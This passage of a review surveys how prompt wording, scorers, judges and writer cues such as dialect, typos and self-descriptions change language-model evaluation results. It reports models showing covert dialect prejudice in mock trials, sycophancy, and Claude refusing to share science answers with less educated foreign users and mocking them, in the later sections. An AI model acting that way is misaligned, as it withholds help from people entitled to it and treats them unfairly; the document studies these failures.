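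The effect of a prompt template also varies from example to example. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, the pairing of template and example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples, and for more than 70% on some tasks. A template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. If a layout affected answers only by leading the model to treat the prompt as an exam, one might expect its effect to be more uniform across examples.

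Such a shift could still exist without changing whether the model answers correctly. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* found that changing the template usually changed a model's raw output scores more than changing the question did. Much of that change may shift the scores of all the answer options together without altering their ranking, in which case accuracy doesn't capture it. The changes in scores could come from the model inferring the prompt's source or from a simpler tendency to continue familiar patterns.

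### Rewording alignment tests

Researchers also use fixed prompts to test whether models are honest or manipulative, and a change in wording could make a model look better or worse behaved than it is. In mid-2026, a small team on an AI safety training programme spent five days testing whether this happens. They expected rewording to affect more capable models less, and superficial changes such as typos and layout to matter less than changes in tone or framing.

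One study used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations of each prompt, then tested 14 models of widely varying capability. Separate tests measured honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Other language models scored the replies. The study found no clear link between a model's capability and its sensitivity to wording, and deeper changes in wording didn't have consistently larger effects. Wording did seem to matter on the sycophancy test, where almost every model's score changed more between variations than between repeats of the original prompt. But the changes had no consistent direction across models and tests.

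The absence of a trend is weak evidence that none exists, because the experiment was small. It used only two original prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. The team ran each variation four times, which gives eight replies per model for each variation on the honesty test. If a model is honest half the time, a score from eight independent replies has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Many models also scored close to the top or bottom of the scale on the original prompts, so their scores had little room to move in one direction. The team changed only the user's message, not the developer's standing instructions, and did not test longer conversations.

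Presenting the request as hypothetical was the one exception. It made models more sycophantic, and the effect was significantly smaller in more capable models. However, a few Llama models at the low end of the capability scale account for much of that correlation. With 26 variations and three tests, there were also up to 78 possible correlations, and about four would reach the 5% significance level by chance. A hypothetical request also differs in meaning from a real one, so a model that treats it differently is not necessarily responding to an unintended cue.

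## How much measured sensitivity comes from the scoring

A prompt's form can change a model's score even when the model's answer stays right, because a scoring program may recognise the answer in one form and miss it in another. *Flaw or Artifact?* argues that this accounts for much of the sensitivity in published results. The study tested four small open models and three commercial ones on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. It scored five of the benchmarks both with their usual rigid methods and with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

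The gap between the two methods was sometimes large. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent across templates.

| Benchmark | Average rank correlation, rigid scoring | Average rank correlation, judge |
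|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A correlation of 1 means that two templates rank the models identically. With four models, swapping two that are adjacent in the ranking lowers it to 0.8. Scoring with the judge therefore made the ranking stable across templates on ARC-Challenge but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

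### How a scorer creates the effect

For these three benchmarks, the rigid method was log-likelihood scoring, which doesn't read a reply. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable option as the answer. This works well if the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model is about to write a letter. But one of the 12 templates asked for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". If the pens question appears in that template, a model that follows the instruction will give nearly all its probability to the word "I". The letters A to D might share the remaining 1%, and which of them is most probable could depend on little more than how often replies start with each letter. The model could still choose option B, the right answer, later in its reply. This would explain how Gemma-2's accuracy could fall to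 25%, the level of guessing among four options.

Strict matching of written answers causes a similar problem. For NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the rigid method counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". Rigid rules can work if they recognise equivalent answers, as the MATH benchmark's rules do for mathematical expressions. On MATH, the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method.

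The standard deviation also fell for older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it dropped from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge scored the answers, so scoring may have inflated the sensitivity reported in some early work on Llama-2, possibly including FormatSpread.

Still, "artefact" is too strong a word for the multiple-choice results, because the two scoring methods measure different behaviour. Log-likelihood scoring uses the model's probabilities before it writes anything, while the judge reads the finished reply. The templates changed Gemma-2's probabilities, which is the kind of change an index such as POSIX is designed to detect, but they had little effect on its average accuracy once it had written an answer. Seleznyov and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with small models varying less when scored by comparing option probabilities. The result probably depends on whether the templates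 lead a model to begin its reply with an option's label.

A cleaner test keeps the replies and changes only the scorer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) did this for some of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks it audited. Primus-Merged, a model specialised in cybersecurity, scored 0.3% when its replies had to match the correct answer exactly, and 80.0% when the same replies only had to begin with it.

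They also compared log-likelihood scoring with scoring of generated text, and the choice of method reversed the order of two models. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on generated text, but with log-likelihood scoring Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and Gemma-4 scored 86.6%. A comparison of large and small models with one rigid scorer may therefore partly measure how well the scorer suits each model, and the error could favour either the large or the small models.

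### Stable averages and unstable answers

To check the judge, three students marked Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. They agreed closely with the judge on most benchmarks. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions got the same verdict under every template. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge but only 52% on GPQA, where at least one template changed whether Gemma-2 was right on 24 of the 50 questions. *Flaw or Artifact?* still takes these results as evidence that templates barely matter.

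Agreement across all 12 templates is a demanding standard, however, and it gets harder to meet as templates are added. The students' verdicts also give a figure for pairs of templates. Fleiss' kappa compares the observed agreement between pairs, $P$, with the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1 - P = (1-\kappa)(1-P_e)$$

When each answer is scored only as right or wrong, the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is at least 0.5. Kappa was 0.67 on GPQA, so the verdicts from two templates differed on average on at most about 16% of the questions ($0.33 \times 0.5$).

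When verdicts on individual questions change between two templates, most of the changes cancel out in the average score. If the verdict changes on 80 of 500 questions, and each is equally likely to change in either direction, the scores typically differ by $\sqrt{80}$, or about nine questions, which is 1.8 percentage points.

Small shifts in probability could explain why Gemma-2's answers changed, so the changes don't show that it treated the templates as meaningful. The experiment used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. If two answers have probabilities of 51% and 49%, the model gives the first every time, but a trivial change to the prompt can reverse the order. GPQA is hard enough that Gemma-2 may have been close to guessing on many questions.

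The results also provide little evidence about cues to who the writer is or what the setting is. Most of the templates varied the wording, the option labels, or the instructions for the reply. NarrativeQA's templates did set scenes, including a game show, a legal deposition and a spy briefing, but they explicitly told the model how to respond. None of the benchmarks tested typos or dialect.

*Brittlebench* tested typos and other changes to words, such as deletions and extra spaces. It asked models for only the answer letter on multiple-choice questions, and measured how much accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each type.

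| Model | Loss from word-level changes | Loss from padding the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 points | 10.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 points | 16.5 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 points | 5.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 points |

The padding consisted of characters such as quotation marks and blank lines around the prompt. Its effect was much smaller in the stronger models, while the effect of altered words declined only slightly. This fits the idea that the trend depends on whether a cue is informative. But altered words also make a question harder to read, so their remaining effect need not come from the model inferring something about the writer.

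### Typos that seemed to improve a score

In a small 2026 experiment, researchers added typos to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and gave the tasks to several of Anthropic's Claude models with extended reasoning turned off. As the typo rate rose to 16%, accuracy fell by 9% for Opus, the larger model, but rose by 22% for the smaller Haiku.

Typos raised the scores of both Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark, but not those of small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families. On two other benchmarks, typos lowered Haiku's scores. The experimenters first considered whether messy text made Haiku try harder, as hard-to-read fonts are said to do for students. They used reply length as a rough measure of effort, and replies got shorter as typos increased.

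Haiku's measured accuracy rose with typos because of the grader. Haiku and Opus often wrote several blocks of code in one reply, and the grader checked only the last. With more typos, Haiku switched from several blocks to a single block in about 20% of cases, so the grader missed fewer correct solutions. When the experimenters graded every block, Haiku's accuracy no longer rose with typos. Changing only the grader raised one Haiku score from 31% to 53%.

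The typos changed how Haiku laid out its replies, but they did not make it better at programming. A different grader could have made the same change in layout look like a loss of skill. For example, if the first block usually held the best solution, a grader that read only the first block would have given clean prompts higher scores. Counting a reply as correct if any block works is also biased, because replies with several blocks get extra chances.

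The experiment doesn't explain why typos led Haiku to write fewer blocks. Other small models didn't show the same rise in accuracy, which counts against weak pretraining as a general cause. The highest typo rates were also far above the roughly 3% that the experimenters estimated for human writing, and the models were mostly robust up to that level.

### Judges add variation of their own

Replacing a rigid scorer with a language model adds another source of error, because measured sensitivity can depend on which model is the judge. When *Flaw or Artifact?* used GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, most results barely changed. But the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.5 points with that judge and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers, even though checking a multiple-choice answer is a simple task.

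Judging quality or safety is harder because there may be no reference answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in a judge's individual scores came from differences between repeated scores for the same question. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed a safety benchmark scored by three judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average result, while prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%.

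A judge can create prompt sensitivity by being inconsistent or by reacting to the style of a reply, but not by being always strict, since that lowers the scores for every version of the prompt equally. For instance, a typo might make a model write more briefly, and a judge that prefers long replies would then score the reply lower. Some judges even reward replies with no content. These problems could also have affected the five-day project that reworded honesty and sycophancy tests, since language models scored those replies too.

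### Ceilings and sampling noise

High scores vary less for a purely statistical reason. If a model answers $n$ independently drawn questions and gets a share $p$ right, the standard error of its score, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of an accuracy score on 500 questions is 2.2 points for a model that gets 60% right and 0.8 points for one that gets 97% right. If each model takes 12 tests of 500 fresh questions, all with the same prompt, the expected gap between its best and worst scores is about 7 points for the weaker model and 2.5 for the stronger one. Someone who thought each test used a different version of the prompt would conclude that the stronger model was less sensitive.

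Using the same questions for every version removes much of this noise, but high accuracy still limits how far scores can vary, which affects the judge's results. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-4.1-mini had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about half that of Llama 3.1 8B, but it averaged 96% against Llama's 83%. As a share of the largest standard deviation possible at each average, the two were almost equal, at 2.8% and 2.7%, so the stronger model's apparent advantage came entirely from its higher accuracy.

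Harder questions and probability-based measures can help gauge sensitivity, and so can error rates. A drop in accuracy from 97% to 95% raises the number of errors by two thirds, while a drop from 60% to 58% raises it by only 5%.

*Brittlebench* takes another approach, dividing the variance in correctness into a part due to the difficulty of the questions and a part due to the prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\bigr)}_{\text{question difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\bigr]}_{\text{prompt}}$$

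Here $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question, and $P$ is the version of the prompt. The prompt's share can stay high even when accuracy is near its ceiling. It was over half on MMLU and GPQA. The researchers attribute this to saturation, because once models answer most questions correctly, their remaining errors depend more on the form of the prompt. But the researchers ran each prompt only once, so the measured share also includes any random variation between runs and is an upper limit on the prompt's true share.

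Separating the two requires repeated runs. Miller shows that if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, is a poor substitute. It removes run-to-run noise, but a question the model got right 55% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question it got right 45% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. A small change in the prompt can then switch the model from always right to always wrong, or the reverse.

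Comparing scores question by question also makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers two models that each solve about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval. Comparing their overall averages can reliably distinguish them only if they differ by at least about 11 points. Comparing them on each problem and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. The same method works for comparing two versions of a prompt.

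### Reporting results

The case for routinely testing several prompts goes back to *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), which tested 20 models on 39 tasks, most with well over a hundred paraphrased instructions each. It proposed reporting a model's best score for developers who can choose one prompt and keep it, and its average score for those who want to know how robust the model is. A combined score multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between the two. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best instruction but averaged 17%, which gives a combined score of $0.74 \times (1 - 0.57)$, or about 32%.

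The problems with scoring and noise both apply to this work. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching on the BIG-bench tasks, so some of the variation may come from correct answers that were marked wrong because of their format. They also tested each instruction on only 100 questions. If 200 instructions all had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 64% by luck. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check a chosen prompt on new questions.

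Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found that none separated out the variance due to prompts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun to publish guidance, including *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which recommends explicit statistical models that can estimate the difficulty of each question and divide the variance among its sources.

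Researchers studying unintended cues should report the share of questions whose verdict changes between prompt versions and the share of replies that the scorer could not read, as well as the average and spread across versions. They should also keep the replies so that others can rescore them. In the Haiku experiment, the stored replies exposed the error.

Studies also need to run the same prompt repeatedly to distinguish changes caused by the prompt from changes that would have happened anyway. Repeats are an inefficient way to estimate average accuracy, though. On MMLU, Messing found that a fixed budget was better used for more questions and then, once those ran out, for more prompt versions.

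To show that a particular cue matters, a study also needs to compare it with harmless edits of similar size. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when the patient's gender was changed, and 14.1% when one sentence was paraphrased. In a separate test on two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects of gender or writing style exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text. A paraphrase can shift the meaning slightly, so this comparison may miss some real effects.

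Comparisons across model sizes also need to report how much scores vary across repeated runs, not just a ratio such as *ReJump*'s, which divides variation across prompts by variation across runs. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that stronger models vary less between runs. Suppose the standard deviation across prompts is 1 point in both a small and a large model, but the standard deviation across runs is 1 point in the small model and 0.5 in the large one. The ratio is then 1 for the small model and 2 for the large one, so the large model looks twice as sensitive even though prompts affected both equally.

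## Experiments in which errors, dialect or style reveal the writer

A beginner's bugs, a dialect and a hesitant tone all reveal something about the writer, while a dash in place of a colon reveals almost nothing. If language models infer the source of a text, as the Bayesian account of in-context learning proposes, cues that reveal the writer should affect them most, and the effect should grow with stronger pretraining. The dialect results fit this prediction best. The results for buggy code fit it too, although the way researchers measured the effect favours that result. Other writing styles and self-descriptions also influence models, but their influence doesn't change steadily with model size.

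### Buggy code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (OpenAI, 2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models trained further on public code from GitHub, and tested how bugs in the prompt affect the code it writes. The researchers wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 problems from the HumanEval benchmark, for example with an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character. These solutions often ran without errors but gave wrong answers. Codex then had to solve 158 problems, each placed after three example problems with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy. The bugs were in other functions, so they did not prevent a correct solution to the new problem.

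Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples, and this effect grew with model size. Adding a comment with the instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Like a base model, Codex was trained to predict code rather than to assist users, so more bugs were a sensible prediction after buggy code.

Unfamiliar input could also have made the model perform worse. The researchers thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen types of bugs that are common there.

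The gap between scores after correct and buggy examples grows with model size, but this does not necessarily mean that larger models respond more strongly to bugs. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper on tasks where larger models do worse, notes that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after buggy examples. Larger models also scored higher after correct examples, so the same proportional drop takes more points off their scores. Suppose a small model solves 10% of problems after correct examples and 8% after buggy ones, while a large model solves 30% and 24%. The gap triples from 2 points to 6, although each model has lost a fifth of its score.

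*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put potential bugs in the function the model had to finish. On problems adapted from HumanEval, four models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters passed 41.1–54.9% of the time when the starting code was sound, but only 0.5–3.1% when it contained a potential bug. They did better with no starting code (3.9–9.3%) than with the potential bug. A 16-billion-parameter model had similar trouble.

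The researchers suspected that the models often ignored the bug, since their most common completions stayed the same. In other cases the output changed a lot, but the model still failed to work around the bug. Both failures could happen without the model inferring that it was imitating a bad programmer. The Codex experiment is better evidence of that inference, because there the model could have ignored the bugs and still succeeded.

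All these models are far weaker than the coding assistants of 2026, whose developers also train them by rewarding code that passes tests. That training favors good code even after bad code, so the Codex trend may not hold for the newer assistants. OpenAI's researchers suggested one remedy that uses source inference, in which developers label the training code by quality and then put the "high quality" label in the prompt when someone uses the model.

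### Dialect

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standard American English. A tweet might contain "they be feelin too real" and its translation "they feel too real". The researchers put each version into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability of adjectives like "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word.

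Let $a_i$ be a prompt with the African American English version of tweet $i$, and $s_i$ the same prompt with the standard version. The association between an adjective $x$ and the dialect is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{p(x \mid a_i)}{p(x \mid s_i)}$$

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after one version and 1% after the other, that pair contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. To measure stereotype strength, Hofmann and colleagues averaged $q$ over the adjectives that Americans most often applied to African Americans in a 1933 study, then subtracted the average for all the other adjectives. They also repeated the experiment with unpaired tweets, whose topics can differ as they do in real life, and got largely the same results.

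The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with the dialect were all negative, including "dirty", "stupid" and "lazy". GPT-4's were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When Hofmann and colleagues instead asked explicitly about Black people, GPT-4's top adjectives were all positive, such as "intelligent" and "brilliant". The researchers call the associations with dialect covert prejudice and those with race overt prejudice.

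The dialect also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was an unrelated tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of Standard American English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of Standard American English.

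The models seem to be inferring something about the speaker rather than being confused by unfamiliar grammar. The effects have a consistent direction, and different cues to the same fact have the same effect. Each of eight features of the dialect, including "finna" and "ain't", strengthened the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features had stronger effects. Hofmann and colleagues also found that the results could not be adequately explained by a general negativity toward dialects or toward departures from standard English.

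Across four size classes, larger models predicted text in African American English better. They also showed stronger covert prejudice but weaker overt prejudice. This is among the clearest published cases in which an informative cue has more influence on models that have learned it better.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, of the 12 models, were in the largest size class, and both had been trained with human feedback, so the final increase in size coincides with a change in post-training. Second, the score is a ratio of probabilities, like the POSIX index, and might rise simply because larger models are more confident. But overt prejudice, measured by the same score, fell as models got larger, so greater confidence can't be the whole explanation.

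Covert prejudice persists in newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same pairs of tweets to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They gave worse ratings to African American English, and the difference was generally larger when they saw both versions of a tweet together, as they might when ranking job applicants. For some Llama models, however, seeing both versions did not consistently increase the bias.

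Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race without showing a tweet, whereas Kondapally and colleagues showed the tweet and labelled its dialect. A model could be positive about Black people in general and still become harsher when a label confirms what it has inferred from the text. The three newer models differ in too many other ways to test whether size affects the bias.

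### What models can infer about a writer

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, found that pretrained language models can infer personal attributes from a person's writing. According to *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), which summarises that work, the attributes include age, location and occupation, and the clues in the text can be indirect. Neither removing identifying details from the text nor the models' alignment training prevented the inference.

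The researchers asked for these inferences, so the results measure detection. They also don't separate style from content. Someone who mentions a delayed tram and a night shift reveals something about their city and job, however carefully they write.

Some attributes are much harder to infer. In *The Medium is the Message*, a study of medical advice, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) removed the markers of gender from patients' messages and asked four models to guess whether each patient was male or female. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, did best, with 55% correct. So we can't assume that a larger model will infer more about the writer from every text.

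### Worse answers for some users

If a model infers that a user has little education, it might explain more simply, but it might also give a worse answer. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a fictional user's short self-description. One user was a neuroscientist from Boston, and another was a man from a Russian village who wrote in broken English about fishing and old cars.

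These two users differ in almost everything, so a smaller comparison is the most informative. In it, the researchers kept the language and hobbies nearly the same and varied only education and country. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 science questions.

| Self-description | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| United States, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
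| United States, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iran, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iran, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

The descriptions barely changed GPT-4's accuracy. Llama lost accuracy with every description, and did worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one, so much of its loss may come from the extra text itself rather than from the user traits it described. Claude's loss was small for educated users from either country and very large for the less educated Iranian.

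Claude often failed to give information it had. When one question came without a self-description, it correctly identified nuclear bombs in its answer. When the same question came from a less educated Russian user, it refused to discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. Across both sets of questions, Claude refused 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users and 3.6% of the time when there was no self-description. Among the Claude replies that the researchers annotated, 43.7% of those to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language, compared with under 1% of those to highly educated users. Some replies imitated broken English.

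Poole-Dayan and colleagues draw no conclusion about model size, and a comparison of three models from different developers could not support one. They suspect that post-training causes part of the effect. People who rate replies may prefer answers that confirm their own mistaken beliefs, and training may also discourage models from answering users they might mislead. Because a self-description is a deliberate statement, the experiment shows what models do with information about a user but doesn't measure how readily they infer it from spelling or grammar.

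In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested the effect of the writing itself. They used a language model to translate Chinese speakers' real chatbot requests into English at controlled levels of fluency, from 1 to 4 on each of five scales: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout). They gave 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 open models, and another model rated the replies from 1 to 5.

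The models mostly did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but they tended to match the prompt's organisation and vocabulary, so a poorly organised request got a less well organised reply. A one-level improvement on a fluency scale was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the reply's overall quality, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size. If the relationship is linear, moving from the lowest to the highest level on the most influential scale would correspond to a rise of 0.42 points, as much as making the model 100 times larger.

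Part of this effect doesn't depend on inferring who the writer is. The content scale measures how well the prompt develops its ideas, and a less developed request is harder to answer well. Mechanics is closer to an unintended cue, and it had one of the larger effects, including when Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. But misspelt text is also harder to read, which may explain some of that effect. The figure for model size describes how size affects quality in general, not whether larger models lose less quality when a prompt is badly written.

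### Confidence, distress and flattery

Users also reveal their state of mind. In *SyPS* (2026), Huang, Fu and Ren tested whether this changes a model's tendency to side with the user. They presented each situation in eight versions: one neutral, one with an instruction to judge independently, and six in which the user sounded confident, sounded unsure, asked for reassurance, claimed that others agreed, expressed distress or invited a different view. The situations included unsupported claims and posts by people an online community had judged to be in the wrong.

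The researchers labelled each answer as sycophantic or not, then counted how often two versions of the same situation got different labels. If $k$ of the eight answers are sycophantic, the sensitivity score is

$$\text{SPSS} = \frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

The score is zero if all eight answers get the same label, 0.25 if one differs, and 0.57 if they split evenly. A model that always flatters the user therefore gets the same score, zero, as one that never does.

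In a check with one set of unsupported claims, asking for reassurance raised sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points, and the instruction to judge independently lowered it by 19.6. Expressing distress had almost no effect on these claims, but raised sycophancy by 5.2 points in the judgements of people's conduct. Rewording the request for reassurance and the instruction did not change the direction of either effect.

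Size did not predict the score well. Among nine open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, was the least sensitive on average, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely. One model at the top of the range is not enough to establish a trend. The score also penalises models for following instructions. A model that flatters the user in all eight versions scores 0, while one that flatters in seven but follows the instruction to be independent in the eighth scores 0.25, although it behaves better. Most of these cues are explicit requests or statements, so a model may respond to them without inferring anything from style.

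### Typos and tone in patients' messages

Gourabathina and colleagues studied how incidental style affects the medical advice that models give. They collected 208 patient requests for advice, of which 61 were model-written cancer cases and 147 came from Reddit posts. They altered each message in nine ways and asked GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med for advice. The smaller Llama 3 model also labelled all the replies by whether they advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or use a medical resource such as a test.

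The study compared every change in advice with the changes that occurred when the same model answered the original message again. The table shows by how many percentage points changes in advice about managing at home exceeded that baseline.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
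| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Dramatic language, such as adding "wow" and "really", had the largest effect, which could mean that the models dismiss patients who seem to exaggerate. But the other results don't fit the simple explanation that the models infer the type of patient. Gourabathina and colleagues chose typos to represent patients with limited English or little experience of technology, yet typos reduced care less than putting the whole message in lower case did.

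Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so if the models wrongly withheld care more often, they must have made fewer errors of other kinds. The researchers describe their results as general brittleness and do not claim that a given change will reliably push the advice in one direction.

A further experiment supports that description. On 1,333 diagnostic cases, drawn mostly from medical exam questions, every type of change lowered accuracy by about 5 to 9 points, whether the model read a summary of the case or questioned a simulated patient. Swapping the patient's gender lowered accuracy about as much as adding typos, although the researchers had excluded conditions where gender matters. Because the loss hardly depended on the cue, it is more likely to have come from disruption than from the model inferring something different about each kind of patient.

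The effects sometimes differed between men and women. After the researchers added spaces, models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. The researchers also found differences when they grouped patients by the gender the model had guessed. GPT-4, for instance, never recommended urgent action for a cancer patient it guessed was female. It may treat women's cases as less urgent, or it may guess "male" when a case looks urgent. The second explanation is plausible because the guesses were barely better than chance, so they may have depended on the symptoms.

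### When using the cue is a fault

A good assistant adapts to some cues about its user. Someone whose code looks like a beginner's probably wants a simple solution with an explanation, and someone with limited English may prefer short sentences. Huang and colleagues propose that a model should adapt its tone but keep its core judgement stable when the facts are the same. By that rule, Claude could have explained the science questions more simply to the less educated users, but should not have given them fewer correct answers.

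A model can infer something accurate about a writer and still not be justified in how it uses the inference. A user who describes leaving school early may not know a technical term, but that is a reason to explain the term, not to withhold the answer. A defendant's dialect may be good evidence of where they grew up, but it is no evidence that they committed a crime.

The rule is harder to apply when the writer's style is relevant evidence. A patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" has given slightly weaker evidence of a rash than one who writes "I've developed a rash", so the advice might reasonably differ. Clinicians respond to such signals too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how clinicians and models change their treatment decisions when a patient's gender, writing style or message format changes. A change in a model's advice would be easier to defend if clinicians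 made the same change, though clinicians have biases too.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* offers a stricter test of what counts as a fault. A model is misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, and it could both give the preferred output and tell when the user wants it. The researchers say Codex met these conditions because it wrote better code after good examples and could probably learn to recognise a request for correct code. Llama 3's losses on the science questions are harder to classify, since the added text may have made the model less capable.

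### Whether post-training removes the influence

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5 to look for the effect of that feedback. Favourability is the average rating of a model's five most strongly associated adjectives, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the prompt reveals | Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
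| Race, by name | Stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Race, by name | Favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Dialect only | Stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Dialect only | Favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Both measures improved significantly when the prompt named a race, but neither changed significantly when it contained only the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal their prejudice. A simpler explanation is that the training covered questions about race but not dialect, so it changed only the behaviour that raters could see and object to. Covert stereotype strength rose from 0.153 to 0.187, but this rise is too uncertain to show that feedback made the prejudice worse. The two models' training probably differed in other ways too.

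Training aimed directly at dialect had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned models to give the dialect and standard versions of a tweet the same ratings, using the model's own ratings of the standard version as the target. This reduced the average difference for some traits when the models rated tweets one at a time, but did not consistently help when they rated the two versions side by side, which the training had not covered. Prompting the models to avoid bias often helped too, but less reliably.

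Post-training seems to affect ordinary style matching more than pretraining does. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models on how much they adopt the other speaker's writing style in a conversation. On one measure, the novelty of the words in a reply, people scored 0.757, where a lower score means more borrowing from the other speaker.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
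|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.666 | 0.706 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.681 | 0.725 |
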